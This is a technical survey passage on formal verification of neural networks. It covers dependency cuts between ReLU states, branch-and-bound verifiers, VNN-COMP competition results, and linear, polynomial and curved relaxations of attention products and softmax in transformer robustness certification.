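BICCOS certified more images than alpha-CROWN in the ℓ2 tests by Chiu and colleagues, but it also splits cases, so those results do not measure the effect of the cuts alone.

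### Dependencies between ReLU states

Some combinations of neuron states are impossible regardless of the property being verified. In *Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis*, Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues (2020) search for pairs of unstable neurons in which a particular state of one neuron fixes the state of the other. Each dependency rules out a quarter of all combinations of states.

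For two neurons in the same layer, the test computes the range of each pre-activation when the other is zero. In the original example, z1 = 0 means x2 = −x1, so z2 = 2·x1 can have either sign and there is no dependency. If a bias of 1.5 is added to both neurons, z2 lies in [1, 2] when z1 = 0, and by symmetry z1 lies in [1, 2] when z2 = 0. If one neuron is inactive, the other must therefore be active, which gives the cut s1 + s2 ≥ 1.

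Between consecutive layers, the test checks whether making one neuron inactive fixes the sign of another's pre-activation. For instance, suppose a neuron in the second layer has pre-activation a − b, where a and b are ReLU outputs in [0, 2] and [0, 1], so the pre-activation has interval [−1, 2]. If the neuron that computes b is inactive, then b = 0, the interval becomes [0, 2], and the second-layer neuron is always active.

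Botoeva and colleagues run these tests during the search, because fixing some neurons narrows the intervals of others and reveals more dependencies. Their tool, Venus, adds the resulting cuts to a mixed-integer program. They report that it was at least ten times faster than competing tools on ACAS Xu, MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. Venus also splits the input set and uses symbolic intervals, so the dependency cuts account for only part of the speed-up.

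### Multi-neuron constraints in every case

MN-BaB, the verifier by Ferrari and colleagues, combines case splitting with PRIMA's constraints over groups of neurons. At each ReLU layer, back-substitution first adds the group constraints with their multipliers, then replaces each neuron with a linear bound, and finally adds the split constraints. MN-BaB tunes all the slopes and multipliers together on a graphics processor.

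The multipliers also help to choose the next split. A large multiplier means that the bound depends strongly on the constraint, so MN-BaB scores each neuron by the constraints that contain it, weighted by their multipliers. It then divides the score by the estimated amount of computation needed for the new bounds.

Ferrari and colleagues tested the components separately on two residual CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture, using 100 images and ε = 1/255. Network B was trained with stronger regularisation. The table gives the share of images certified and the average time per image.

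| Method | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither group constraints nor splitting | 30% (0.4 s) | 58% (0.7 s) |
| Group constraints only | 39% (13.2 s) | 61% (4.1 s) |
| Splitting only | 42% (247.1 s) | 61% (78.3 s) |
| Both | 47% (212.8 s) | 63% (65.5 s) |
| Both, with the new rules for choosing splits | 55% (170.7 s) | 67% (37.8 s) |
| Survived attack | 75% | 71% |

On network A, using group constraints without splitting came within three percentage points of using splitting alone and took about a twentieth of the time. Where splitting was necessary, the constraints reduced the number of cases by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

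Splitting helps less as the number of unstable neurons grows, because each split removes only one neuron's error. Suppose all unstable neurons contribute equally to the error and a proof requires removing a tenth of it. With 100 unstable neurons, this takes ten splits and up to 1,024 cases. With 1,000, it takes 100 splits and up to about 10^30 cases. In practice, neurons contribute unequally, and one split can stabilise others, so a good choice of neurons can help a lot. But on a deeper residual network, MN-BaB certified only 23% of the images and beta-CROWN 18%, while the attack failed on 70%. MN-BaB spent an average of 371 seconds per image.

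Splitting with fast bounds may not be the best approach for small networks. On a small convolutional MNIST network, PRIMA combined with a partial mixed-integer encoding certified 73.2% of the images, the same share that survived the attack, while MN-BaB certified at most 71.0%.

### Clipping the ranges of inputs and neurons

Each split restricts the inputs, so the verifier could recompute the interval of every hidden neuron. This is usually too slow, so most implementations keep the intervals they computed at the start. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which recomputing the bounds takes 10 seconds per case. Its method keeps the linear bounds on each neuron in terms of the inputs and evaluates them over a smaller input set, which takes 0.3 seconds.

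Relaxed clipping shrinks the input box. It uses the split constraints, or the condition that an input could still be a counterexample. On the example network, this proves the property without any split:

1. The first bound is f ≤ x1 + 2. A counterexample needs f ≥ 2.5, so it must have x1 ≥ 0.5.
2. With x1 in [0.5, 1], both pre-activations lie in [−0.5, 2] instead of [−2, 2].
3. The upper line of each triangle becomes 0.8·z + 0.4. Adding the two lines gives f ≤ 1.6·x1 + 0.8 ≤ 2.4.

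Relaxed clipping has no effect when the allowed inputs touch every side of the input box. This happens in the earlier case z1 ≤ 0, where the allowed inputs form a triangle, so z3 keeps its bound of 1.5. Complete clipping bounds each neuron over the exact set of allowed inputs and obtains 0.5. With a single constraint, the only unknown is the multiplier β, and the bound is piecewise linear in β. The optimum is therefore at a value where an input coefficient changes sign, here 1/2 or 1, and the method finds it by sorting these values. With several constraints, the method adjusts one multiplier at a time. In a test, this took 0.0028 seconds per round, compared with 2.47 seconds for a commercial linear programming solver limited to ten iterations.

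Zhou and colleagues report up to 96% fewer cases than without clipping, but fewer cases do not always make verification faster. For proving the stability of neural controllers, Wizwand's third-party leaderboard *Neural Network Verification on lsnc VNN-COMP* shows that complete clipping reduced the number of cases from 142.3 million to 5.3 million, but the time only from 115 to 84 seconds. Both versions proved 40 properties. For networks used in computer systems, Wizwand's *Neural Network Verification on nn4sys VNN-COMP* lists about half as many cases with complete clipping, but the time rose from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds. Relaxed clipping took 1,194 seconds. These leaderboard figures are second-hand, but the reduction in cases for neural controllers agrees with the reported 96%.

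### Splitting smooth functions

A ReLU has two linear pieces, so one split makes its relaxation exact. Functions such as sigmoid, sine and multiplication have no such pieces, but splitting their input range still tightens the relaxation. For x² on [−1, 1], the tightest upper line is the constant 1, which is too high by up to 1. After a split at zero, the upper lines are −x and x, and each is too high by at most 1/4.

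GenBaB extends α,β-CROWN's branch-and-bound to such functions. One application is a network that predicts how a power grid operates. Checking its predictions against the physical constraints involves sines, cosines and squares. Further splits reduce the error but need not eliminate it, so the method can prove a property that holds with some margin but may never prove one that holds by an arbitrarily small margin.

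### How current verifiers compare

The annual VNN-COMP competition runs verifiers on the same problems, using cloud hardware of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. The organisers scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark receives 100.

The table combines the main-track results for 16 benchmarks from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) with the final places from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

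| Tool | Main technique | 2025 score | Solved in 2025 | 2025 place | 2026 place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Bound propagation, splitting and cuts | 1,566.9 | 2,575 | 1 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | Splitting with clause learning | 1,430.2 | 2,437 | 2 | 4 |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes and splitting | 1,228.4 | 2,092 | 3 | 3 |
| CORA | Zonotopes and splitting | 987.2 | 1,872 | 4 | 6 |
| NNV | Star sets | 796.4 | 1,101 | 5 | 5 |
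| nnenum | Star sets | 740.3 | 1,596 | 6 | 11 |
| SobolBox | Sampling | 593.3 | 1,439 | 7 | 12 |

Vibecheck, a new entrant, took second place in 2026. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that the best tools are converging on bound propagation with branch-and-bound on graphics processors. The ranking compares whole tools, so it does not show how much each technique contributes. The count of solved problems also includes SobolBox's robustness claims, which rest on sampling and are not sound proofs.

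In 2025, the organisers found that rounding made some counterexamples violate a property on one computer but not on another. When violations within a tolerance of 10^−6 were accepted, α,β-CROWN's score rose to the maximum of 1,600, and NeuralSAT's count of incorrect or unsupported answers rose from 5 to 17. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample must satisfy the input limits exactly. If its output violates the property only within a tolerance of 10^−4, the tool still gets its points, but the result does not count against another tool's proof.

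### Tests on networks known to be robust

When a verifier runs out of time on an ordinary benchmark, it is often unclear whether the network is robust. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) constructs 225 problems, each with a mathematical proof of robustness, so any failure to certify one is a failure of the verifier.

Several constructions rely on dependencies that single-neuron relaxations lose. In one, paired neurons have pre-activations w·x + b1 and −w·x + b2, and the biases keep at least one neuron in each pair active on every allowed input. In another, the output contains differences ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c) with b > c. These differences are never negative, but relaxing the two ReLUs separately can give a negative lower bound. For a third, Troxell and colleagues computed the exact robustness radius, and the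 test uses a slightly smaller one.

The table shows how many problems each tool solved with a time limit of ten minutes per problem. A dash means the tool did not support the network.

| Construction | Problems | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | Marabou | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with one neuron always active | 14 | 13 | 6 | 14 | 2 | – |
| Just inside the exact radius | 31 | 19 | 27 | 19 | 19 | 24 |
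| Worst case at a corner of the box | 22 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 12 | – |
| Paired biases | 46 | 36 | 35 | 36 | 34 | 31 |
| Layers that shrink perturbations | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| All nine constructions | 225 | 193 | 188 | 160 | 122 | 105 |

No tool was best on every construction. α,β-CROWN solved the most problems overall, but it failed on 12 of the 31 problems near the exact radius, while NeuralSAT failed on only 4 of them. All tools ran on CPUs without GPUs, which probably put the tools designed for GPUs at a disadvantage.

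Several tools wrongly reported robust networks as not robust, largely because of numerical tolerances. A separate test on networks known not to be robust revealed a bug that made one popular verifier certify false properties. Its developers have since fixed the bug.

Troxell and colleagues also found that a large share of unstable neurons had little effect on timeouts when the output depended on only a few input directions. Timeouts became more common when many neurons were unstable and the output's sensitivity was spread over many inputs. On an older benchmark of convolutional networks, for example, seven problems with sensitivity spread over the equivalent of more than 1,000 inputs were each certified by at most two of the five tools.

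## Products of queries, keys and values in attention

In the networks discussed so far, nearly every nonlinear step was a function of one pre-activation. Transformer attention layers also multiply pairs of numbers that both change with the input, and bounding the two numbers by separate intervals loses the dependency between them. Most transformer verifiers therefore enclose each product between planes. Recent methods tune these planes or keep the product as a polynomial. In the small example below, the product is never negative, and the lower bounds on it range from −3 to 0, which is exact.

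### One attention head

A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector. An attention head multiplies the vector of token i by three trained matrices to get a query qi, a key ki and a value vi. It then combines the tokens as follows:

1. The score of token j for token i is aij = qi·kj/√d, where d is the number of coordinates in a key.
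2. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights, sij = exp(aij)/Σm exp(aim). For each i, the weights are positive and sum to 1.
3. The output for token i is oi = Σj sij·vj, a weighted average of the values.

Queries, keys and values are linear in the token vectors, so a verifier can represent them exactly, but the scores and outputs are sums of products. With 20 tokens and 64 coordinates, a head computes 20 × 20 × 64 = 25,600 products for the scores and another 25,600 for the outputs.

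If the attacker can change only one token's vector, the first-layer score qi·kj is nonlinear in the perturbation only when i and j are both that token. Otherwise, at least one factor is constant and the score is linear. But the perturbed token influences the head's output at every position, so in later layers both factors vary in every product. The relaxation of products should therefore matter more in deeper models.

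### Four planes around a product

Suppose x lies in [lx, ux] and y in [ly, uy]. The distances from x and y to the ends of their intervals are never negative, so neither are the products of these distances. Multiplying them out gives two lower and two upper bounds on xy:

- (x − lx)(y − ly) ≥ 0 gives xy ≥ ly·x + lx·y − lx·ly
- (ux − x)(uy − y) ≥ 0 gives xy ≥ uy·x + ux·y − ux·uy
- (x − lx)(uy − y) ≥ 0 gives xy ≤ uy·x + lx·y − lx·uy
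- (ux − x)(y − ly) ≥ 0 gives xy ≤ ly·x + ux·y − ux·ly

These are the McCormick inequalities, which Garth McCormick published in 1976. Together they describe the convex hull of the surface xy over the box, which is a tetrahedron. Like the triangle relaxation of a ReLU, this is the tightest convex relaxation possible given only the input intervals. The gap between xy and either bound is largest at the centre of the box, where it equals the product of the intervals' half-widths.

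Now let q range over [−1, 1] and let k = q, as can happen when a query and a key come from the same token. The product qk is q², which lies in [0, 1]. The planes give

qk ≥ −q − k − 1,  qk ≥ q + k − 1,  qk ≤ q − k + 1,  qk ≤ −q + k + 1.

With k = q, the lower bounds become −2q − 1 and 2q − 1, and both upper bounds become 1. At q = 0, the planes allow every value from −1 to 1, which is no better than interval arithmetic. The value −1 is the average of the products at the box corners (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which no input reaches because q and k always have the same sign.

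### One fixed plane on each side

According to *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Shi and colleagues published the first verifier for transformers in 2020. The verifier extends back-substitution to attention by giving each operation one lower and one upper linear bound. For a product, it always uses the first lower plane and the first upper plane in the list above. Shi and colleagues showed that no other plane has a smaller average gap to xy over the box.

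Bounding the product of a query q and a key k between two planes keeps the linear part of the dependency between them. For example, let q = 2 + e and k = 2 − e, with e in [−1, 1]. Both factors lie in [1, 3], so intervals bound the product by [1, 9]. The lower plane, q + k − 1, equals 3 because e cancels. The upper plane, 3q + k − 3, equals 5 + 2e, which is at most 7. The true product, 4 − e², ranges over [3, 4].

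But a small average gap does not guarantee a good bound. Huang and colleagues point out that a proof depends on the gap at the input where the property comes closest to failing. In the example with k = q, the fixed lower plane is −2q − 1, which falls to −3 at q = 1, looser than even the interval bound of −1. The other lower plane also falls to −3, at q = −1.

### Tuning the planes

Any weighted average of the two lower planes is also a valid lower bound with the same average gap, so a verifier can mix them with weights 1 − α and α, for any α between 0 and 1. With k = q, the mixed plane is (4α − 2)q − 1, and the best choice, α = 1/2, gives a lower bound of −1. Huang and colleagues use gradient descent to tune a separate weight for each bound, much as alpha-CROWN tunes the slopes of ReLU lines.

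They also propose a quadratic alternative, which gives the lower bound (q + k)²/2 − 1 for two factors in [−1, 1]. This bound is convex, so its tangent plane at any point is a valid linear lower bound, and the verifier can tune the point of contact. The table compares the lower bounds for the example. The average gap assumes that q and k vary independently and uniformly over the box.

| Lower bound on qk | Average gap | Lowest value when k = q |
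|---|---|---|
| One fixed plane, −q − k − 1 | 1 | −3 |
| Equal mix of the two planes, −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Quadratic, (q + k)²/2 − 1 | 2/3 | −1 |
| Larger of the two planes | 1/3 | −1 |
| The product itself, as a polynomial | 0 | 0 |

The quadratic has a smaller average gap than any single plane. However, for each of its tangent planes, some weighted average of the two McCormick planes is at least as tight a lower bound everywhere on the box. This is because the pointwise maximum of the McCormick planes is the greatest convex function that stays below the product there, so the quadratic never rises above it.

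Huang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They used sentiment classifiers with one to three attention layers, four heads and 256 hidden dimensions, trained on Yelp reviews or on SST, a collection of sentences from film reviews. The attacker could change one token's vector within a ball. The table gives the largest certified ℓ2 radius, averaged over 60 choices of sentence and position for Yelp and 50 for SST.

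| Dataset and layers | Fixed planes | Tangents | Mixed planes | Gain from mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 | 0.3065 | 0.3179 | 0.3232 | 5.4% |
| Yelp, 2 | 0.2109 | 0.2108 | 0.2213 | 4.9% |
| Yelp, 3 | 0.1300 | 0.1356 | 0.1415 | 8.8% |
| SST, 1 | 0.4657 | 0.4306 | 0.4680 | 0.5% |
| SST, 2 | 0.3291 | 0.3351 | 0.3362 | 2.2% |
| SST, 3 | 0.2706 | 0.2728 | 0.2786 | 3.0% |

Mixing also had the highest average for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls, so it came first in all 18 settings. The new methods beat the fixed planes in more than 85% of cases, but the average gain from mixing was never much above 10%. Mixing includes the fixed planes as a special case, so it should never do worse, but the optimisation sometimes stopped at a poorer choice. For a three-layer model, checking one radius took up to 100 seconds, compared with 21 seconds with the fixed planes.

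### The same planes from a ReLU

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, arrive at the same family of planes by another route. If U1 and U2 are the two upper planes, the smaller of them is

min(U1, U2) = U1 − ReLU(U1 − U2).

The ReLU is subtracted, so an upper bound on the whole expression needs only a linear lower bound on the ReLU. α(U1 − U2) is such a bound for every α in [0, 1], and substituting it gives (1 − α)·U1 + α·U2. The slope of the ReLU bound is therefore the weight on U2, and α = 0 gives Shi and colleagues' plane. This lets Liu and colleagues' tool, BuFFeT, use existing methods for choosing ReLU slopes.

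One version of BuFFeT tunes the slopes by gradient descent, and the other uses DeepPoly's area rule to choose between slopes of 0 and 1. The area rule seems unable to help here. In the example, U1 − U2 = 2(q − k), which ranges from −4 to 4. For any two intervals, U1 − U2 ranges from −w to w, where w is the product of their widths. The two areas the rule compares are always equal, so the published rule gives no basis for choosing between the slopes. The rule-based version still gave different results from the fixed planes, perhaps because of rounding or the way the program breaks ties.

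Liu and colleagues tested ten sentiment classifiers on 140 tasks each. In each task, one word's vector could move within an ℓ1 ball. Eight classifiers were standard transformers with one, two, three or six layers, eight heads and a hidden size of 512. The other two were versions of TinyBERT, a compact language model with four layers. With one layer, BuFFeT did about as well as the fixed planes on SST and slightly better on Yelp. With six layers, BuFFeT's optimised version certified radii up to 3.6 times as large as the fixed planes did, and its rule-based version up to 1.8 times as large. On TinyBERT, the largest improvement was about 2.7 times. The optimised version did worse than the fixed planes on only one of the 1,400 tasks.

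The improvement with depth fits the earlier argument about products with two varying factors. Liu and colleagues report much larger improvements than Huang and colleagues, even though both teams optimise over the same planes. The figures are not comparable, because Liu and colleagues report the largest improvements instead of averages, use models with up to six layers instead of three, and compare BuFFeT with CrownBaF, a particular version of Shi and colleagues' verifier.

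The optimisation is slow. On the six-layer SST model, it took an average of 974 seconds to find the largest certifiable radius, compared with 11 seconds for the fixed planes and 13 for the rule-based version. Across all ten models, the optimised version took 34 to 97 times as long as the fixed planes. In one run, the mixing weights started from random values and needed about 600 steps to overtake the fixed planes. Liu and colleagues suggest starting from the fixed planes, which may avoid part of this time.

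Layer normalisation ordinarily subtracts the mean of a token's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. Subtracting the mean is linear, but the division needs its own relaxation because both its numerator and denominator vary. Liu and colleagues' standard models also leave out this division, so a radius for such a model does not carry over to a transformer with ordinary normalisation.

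The radii are also hard to interpret for text because the perturbation changes a word's vector continuously, whereas a writer can only replace the word with another one. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a ball around a word's vector may contain few vectors that belong to meaningful words.

### Multiplying expressions in shared variables

Zonotope methods write the query and key as linear expressions in shared variables, so they can multiply the expressions out before relaxing anything. For example, if q = 2 + e1 and k = 2 − e1, the product is 4 − e1². A zonotope can keep the constant and any linear terms, but it cannot represent e1², so the verifier has to replace this term with an interval, represented by a new variable.

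The interval is narrower if the verifier uses the fact that both factors in e1·e1 are the same variable. If it treats them as independent, it bounds e1·e1 by [−1, 1] and the product by [3, 5]. If it treats e1·e1 as a square, it bounds e1² by [0, 1] and the product is 3.5 + e2/2, which has the exact range [3, 4].

Even then, the new variable e2 has no link to e1. Suppose one token has score e1² and another has score e1²/2 − 0.1. The first score is always higher, but if the verifier replaces each e1² with a separate new variable, it can only bound the scores to [0, 1] and [−0.1, 0.4]. These bounds allow the second score to be as much as 0.4 above the first.

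*Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) introduces DeepT, a zonotope verifier for transformers. DeepT uses multi-norm zonotopes, which extend ordinary zonotopes to ℓ1 and ℓ2 balls. A multi-norm zonotope can limit the total change in the variables that describe the input, instead of enclosing the ball in a box.

DeepT has its own steps for dot products and the softmax. Relaxing products adds variables, so DeepT also has to limit their number. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) lists variable reduction among its main techniques, along with a constraint that the attention weights sum to 1.

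Bonaert and colleagues report that their verifier, DeepT, certifies average radii 28 times larger than the previous state of the art. But Huang and colleagues say that DeepT is faster than Shi and colleagues' backward-propagation method and does not certify more. The two comparisons may involve different versions of Shi and colleagues' verifier, so the factor of 28 should not count as a general advantage of zonotopes over planes.

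DeepT also certified classifiers against attacks that replace every word in a long text with any of its synonyms. Checking each combination separately would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long. These certificates are easier to interpret than a radius because they cover a list of actual word substitutions.

Some verifiers do not relax the products. *Are Transformers More Robust?* computes the exact size of the smallest harmful perturbation for transformers that use sparsemax, an alternative to the softmax. Its solver keeps the products as quadratic constraints, which Liu and colleagues describe as less scalable than linear bounds.

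### Keeping the product as a polynomial

Polynomial zonotopes can represent e1² exactly, so the multiplication itself loses no precision. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang et al., 2026) applies a constrained version to attention, in which the shared variables may also have to satisfy polynomial equations. The paper mainly uses it to prove that a head always gives its largest weight to the same token. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so it is enough to show that this token's score stays above all the others.

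For two scores, the difference is a polynomial c + Σk ak·ek + Σk,l Hkl·ek·el, where H is symmetric. Its value is at most

c + Σk |ak| + Σk max(0, Hkk) + 2·Σk<l |Hkl|.

This formula uses the fact that a square lies in [0, 1]. For the scores e1² and e1²/2 − 0.1, the second minus the first is −e1²/2 − 0.1. Its upper bound is −0.1, so the first token always gets the larger weight. The formula is not exact in general because it maximises each term separately.

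The multiplication is exact only if no layer normalisation comes before it. The first layer of BERT-tiny, a small language model, meets this condition when the perturbation applies to the vectors that enter that layer. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, normalises the token vectors before computing queries and keys, so its scores also contain independent error terms that do not cancel.

Multiplying two expressions with 128 terms each gives 16,384 products, so the verifier keeps the largest ones and merges the rest into independent errors. Keeping all of them would give an exact result, and keeping none would give interval bounds. Zhang and colleagues report that 16 products were enough for nearly exact results when they also used the constraints.

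Carrying the polynomials through one layer after another produces too many terms, so for deeper layers Zhang and colleagues replace all the earlier layers with a single linear approximation around the unperturbed input. They keep the 64 or 128 input directions with the largest effects and put everything else into a remainder. All tokens share the same variables for these directions, so terms in queries and keys can still cancel. On the second layer of GPT-2, passing the polynomials directly through the first layer certified nothing.

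The table shows how often each method proved that the most-attended token stays the same when all token vectors change within an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε. The attack column gives the share of cases in which sampling and gradient search found no change that made a different token the most attended.

| Model and layer | ε | Polynomials | CROWN | Intervals | Attack failed | Seconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
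| Toy model with 8 dimensions, first | 0.02 | 85.0% | 72.5% | 57.5% | 85.0% | < 0.1 |
| BERT-tiny, second | 0.002 | 92.5% | 51.2% | 3.8% | 95.0% | 0.7 |
| GPT-2 small, first | 0.001 | 70.2% | 43.5% | 52.3% | 72.7% | 5 |
| GPT-2 small, second | 0.001 | 47.9% | 0.2% | 26.9% | 78.1% | 22 |
| GPT-2 medium, second | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 0.8% | 10.7% | 90.9% | 2,700 |

CROWN collapses on the second layer of GPT-2 small because of how it handles the softmax, so the row for that layer does not measure the effect of the products alone. A test on first-layer scores in a 16-dimensional model isolates that effect better. At all six radii, the polynomial method certified every case the attack failed to break, while CROWN certified about 28 percentage points fewer on average.

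GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters, far more than the classifiers in the experiments with planes. However, the perturbation radius is only 0.001 to 0.002, or 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the certificates do not cover replacing even one word. For the model's final output, the method proved that the predicted next token stays ahead of the other 19 most likely tokens in 90% of cases, and ahead of the whole vocabulary in 40%.

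The figures for the second layers and the final outputs also depend on an estimate of the remainder, which Zhang and colleagues compute from samples and multiply by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. They call their certificates sound and found no counterexample in 450 tests, but a sampled estimate can miss the worst case, so these results are not strict proofs. A closed-form bound on the remainder is available, but it is much larger, at least 75 times the sampled estimate on a four-layer toy model.

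## Softmax: bounding attention weights jointly

After bounding the attention scores, a verifier must bound the attention weights that the softmax computes from them. These weights sum to 1, and each depends on every score because they share a denominator. A verifier that bounds the weights one at a time loses both relations. Vertex-Softmax, a method from 2026, preserves both. Given an interval for each score, it finds the exact minimum of any weighted sum of the attention weights, and its main computational step is sorting one list. Its bounds can still be far from the network's real behaviour, because the intervals ignore dependencies between scores computed from the same input.

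For one token, let s1, …, sK be its scores for the K tokens in the text, and let p1, …, pK be the resulting weights. With two tokens,

p1 = exp(s1)/(exp(s1) + exp(s2)) = 1/(1 + exp(s2 − s1)).

Suppose attention covers two tokens, both with the value 3, and their scores lie in [−1, 1]. Each weight then ranges over [0.119, 0.881]. The output 3·p1 + 3·p2 is always 3 because the weights sum to 1, but bounding each weight separately gives [0.72, 5.28]. The ends of this interval would need weights that sum to 0.24 and 1.76.

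### Exponential, sum and reciprocal

Shi and colleagues' verifier splits the softmax into simple steps. It bounds each exponential between two lines, adds the results, bounds the reciprocal of the sum, and multiplies that bound by the exponential of the token's own score. The multiplication loses the dependency between its two factors, both of which include exp(s1). With intervals alone, exp(s1) lies in [0.37, 2.72] and the reciprocal in [0.18, 1.36], so their product could be as large as 3.69, although no weight exceeds 1.

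DeepT avoids the multiplication by dividing through by exp(s1) first, which leaves 1/(1 + exp(s2 − s1)) for two tokens. Intervals then give the exact range of the weight. But bound propagation needs linear bounds, and each step adds error to the one before. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, combine the best features of the two methods into one linear bound. With d = s2 − s1 in [−2, 2], the upper bound on p1 comes about as follows:

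1. The line 0.37(d + 2) touches the exponential at d = −1 and stays below it elsewhere.
2. This line is 0 at d = −2, so the denominator q = 1 + exp(d) gets a lower bound of 1. Its true minimum is 1.14.
3. The reciprocal's upper line over [1, 8.39] is 1.12 − 0.12q.
4. Substituting the first line for exp(d) gives p1 ≤ 1 − 0.044(d + 2).

When the scores are equal, the true weight is 0.5 and this bound is 0.91, which is looser than the constant bound of 0.881 from interval arithmetic. In Wei and colleagues' tests on random scores, the linear upper bound was at least ten times as far from the true weight as the constant bound for weights that tend to be small.

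### Making the weights sum to one

A verifier can add the constraint p1 + … + pK = 1, as Bonaert et al. did in DeepT. According to Wei et al., Shi et al. did not use this constraint.

In a zonotope, the equation becomes a condition on the shared variables. Suppose the verifier has bounded the two weights by

p1 = 1/2 − a·e1 + b·e2,  p2 = 1/2 + a·e1 + b·e3,

where e1 represents the difference between the scores, and e2 and e3 are separate error variables. The weights sum to 1 only if e2 + e3 = 0, so the verifier can replace e3 by −e2. The output 3·p1 + 3·p2 is then exactly 3. Without the replacement, it would range over 3 ± 6b.

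With more than two tokens, requiring the weights to sum to 1 still leaves a gap between the computed bound and the true minimum. For three tokens with scores in [−1, 1] and values 0, 1 and 10, each weight ranges over [0.063, 0.787]. Separate intervals give a lower bound of 0.70 on the output. The sum constraint raises it to 0.78, with weights of 0.787, 0.150 and 0.063, but the true minimum is 1.10. No scores in the range produce those weights, because the first weight reaches 0.787 only if the second score is −1, and the third falls to 0.063 only if the second score is 1. The sum constraint omits this shared dependence on the second score.

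### Curved bounds

Wei and colleagues improve the bounds on each weight by using curves. A convex function is its own tightest convex lower bound, so the verifier needs a straight line only for the function's upper bound. Their first pair of bounds keeps the exponential and the reciprocal as curves where possible. For the upper bound on the weight, this also removes the error in the second step above, because the verifier now uses the denominator's exact minimum, 1.14.

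The second pair of bounds starts from the logarithm of the weight, which for two tokens is −log(1 + exp(d)). This function is concave, so it can serve as its own upper bound. To undo the logarithm, the verifier then needs a straight line above the exponential between −2.13 and −0.13. The exponential curves less over this range than the reciprocal does between 1.14 and 8.39.

The table gives the bounds on p1 at s1 = s2 = 0, where the true weight is 0.5.

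| Bounds on the weight | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.119 | 0.881 |
| Lines at each step | 0.206 | 0.912 |
| Curves, from exponential and reciprocal | 0.210 | 0.790 |
| Curves, from the logarithm | 0.324 | 0.665 |
| Tightest convex relaxation | 0.473 | 0.527 |

The last row is available here because, with two tokens, the weight is a sigmoid of the score difference, which single-neuron methods can relax directly. With more tokens, the weight depends on several differences at once. Wei and colleagues prove that the logarithmic upper bound is never looser than the other curved upper bound for any number of tokens, but they prove the same for the lower bound only with two tokens.

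To use a curve in bound propagation, the verifier replaces it with its tangent plane at the centre of the score intervals. The plane equals the curve at that point, so the values in the table do not change. The verifier makes one linear approximation of the whole softmax instead of one for each step.

The old linear bounds certified 30.0% of 500 images on an MNIST attention network with 98.2% accuracy, when each pixel could change by up to 5/256. Tangents to the first pair of curves certified 62.4%, and tangents to the logarithmic pair certified 69.2%. A variant of the logarithmic lower bound that first subtracts the score with the highest midpoint from the others raised this to 71.6%. The gain was much smaller on a sentiment classifier for film reviews, where the old bounds certified 26.4% of the reviews at the largest perturbation tested and the best new bounds certified 28.2%.

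The curved bounds on softmax need a convex solver. Wei and colleagues used one to bound how bad an ensemble's probability estimates could become under perturbation. On MNIST, using the curved bounds took 92 seconds per image, compared with 11 seconds for the linear ones, and made the final bounds a few percent tighter.

### One plane for the whole score vector

In *GaLileo*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) also relax each weight in a single step, but with planes instead of curves. They argue that earlier verifiers lost precision by splitting the softmax into functions of one variable and neglecting the dependencies among its inputs. A weight rises with its own score and falls with every other score, so it is smallest at one corner of the score intervals and largest at the opposite corner. GaLileo draws the lower plane through the first corner and the upper plane through the second, and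 it chooses the slope for each score separately. This avoids distinguishing up to 3^K combinations of convex and concave ranges.

The published formula for the slopes is not always sound. For example, if s1 lies in [0, 2] and s2 in [−2, 0], the weight p1 is smallest at s1 = s2 = 0, where it is 0.5. Moving either score alone to its other end raises the weight to 0.88, so the formula gives the lower plane 0.5 + 0.19·s1 − 0.19·s2. At s1 = 2 and s2 = −2, this plane equals 1.26, but the weight is only 0.98. Each slope gives a valid bound when only its own score moves from 0, but the weight levels off when both scores move.

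Zhang and colleagues report average certified radii up to 2.9 times as large as those from a version of Shi and colleagues' verifier, in about the same time. For three-layer models trained on film reviews, the gain was at most 9%. They also used the planes in a zonotope verifier, whose radii were 9 to 11% larger than DeepT's with three layers, between 18% smaller and 2% larger with six, and 2.3 to 3.1 times as large with twelve. Zonotopes need parallel upper and lower planes, so tighter planes do not always help. All of these radii are proven only if the code uses different slopes from the published ones.

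### Vertex-Softmax

All these methods bound the individual weights before combining them. But when back-substitution reaches the softmax, the verifier already has a coefficient cj for each weight pj and needs a lower bound on the sum c·p = c1·p1 + … + cK·pK. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) minimises this sum directly over the score box, in which each score varies within its own interval.

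Writing yj = exp(sj) turns the sum into

c·p = (c1·y1 + … + cK·yK)/(y1 + … + yK).

This is an average of the coefficients in which yj is the weight on cj, and each yj varies in its own positive interval. The minimum has a simple form:

1. Change one yj and hold the others fixed. More weight on cj pulls the average towards cj, so the average moves in one direction throughout the interval. It is therefore lowest at one end.
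2. Moving the scores to such ends one after another never raises the average. So some corner of the score box attains the minimum.
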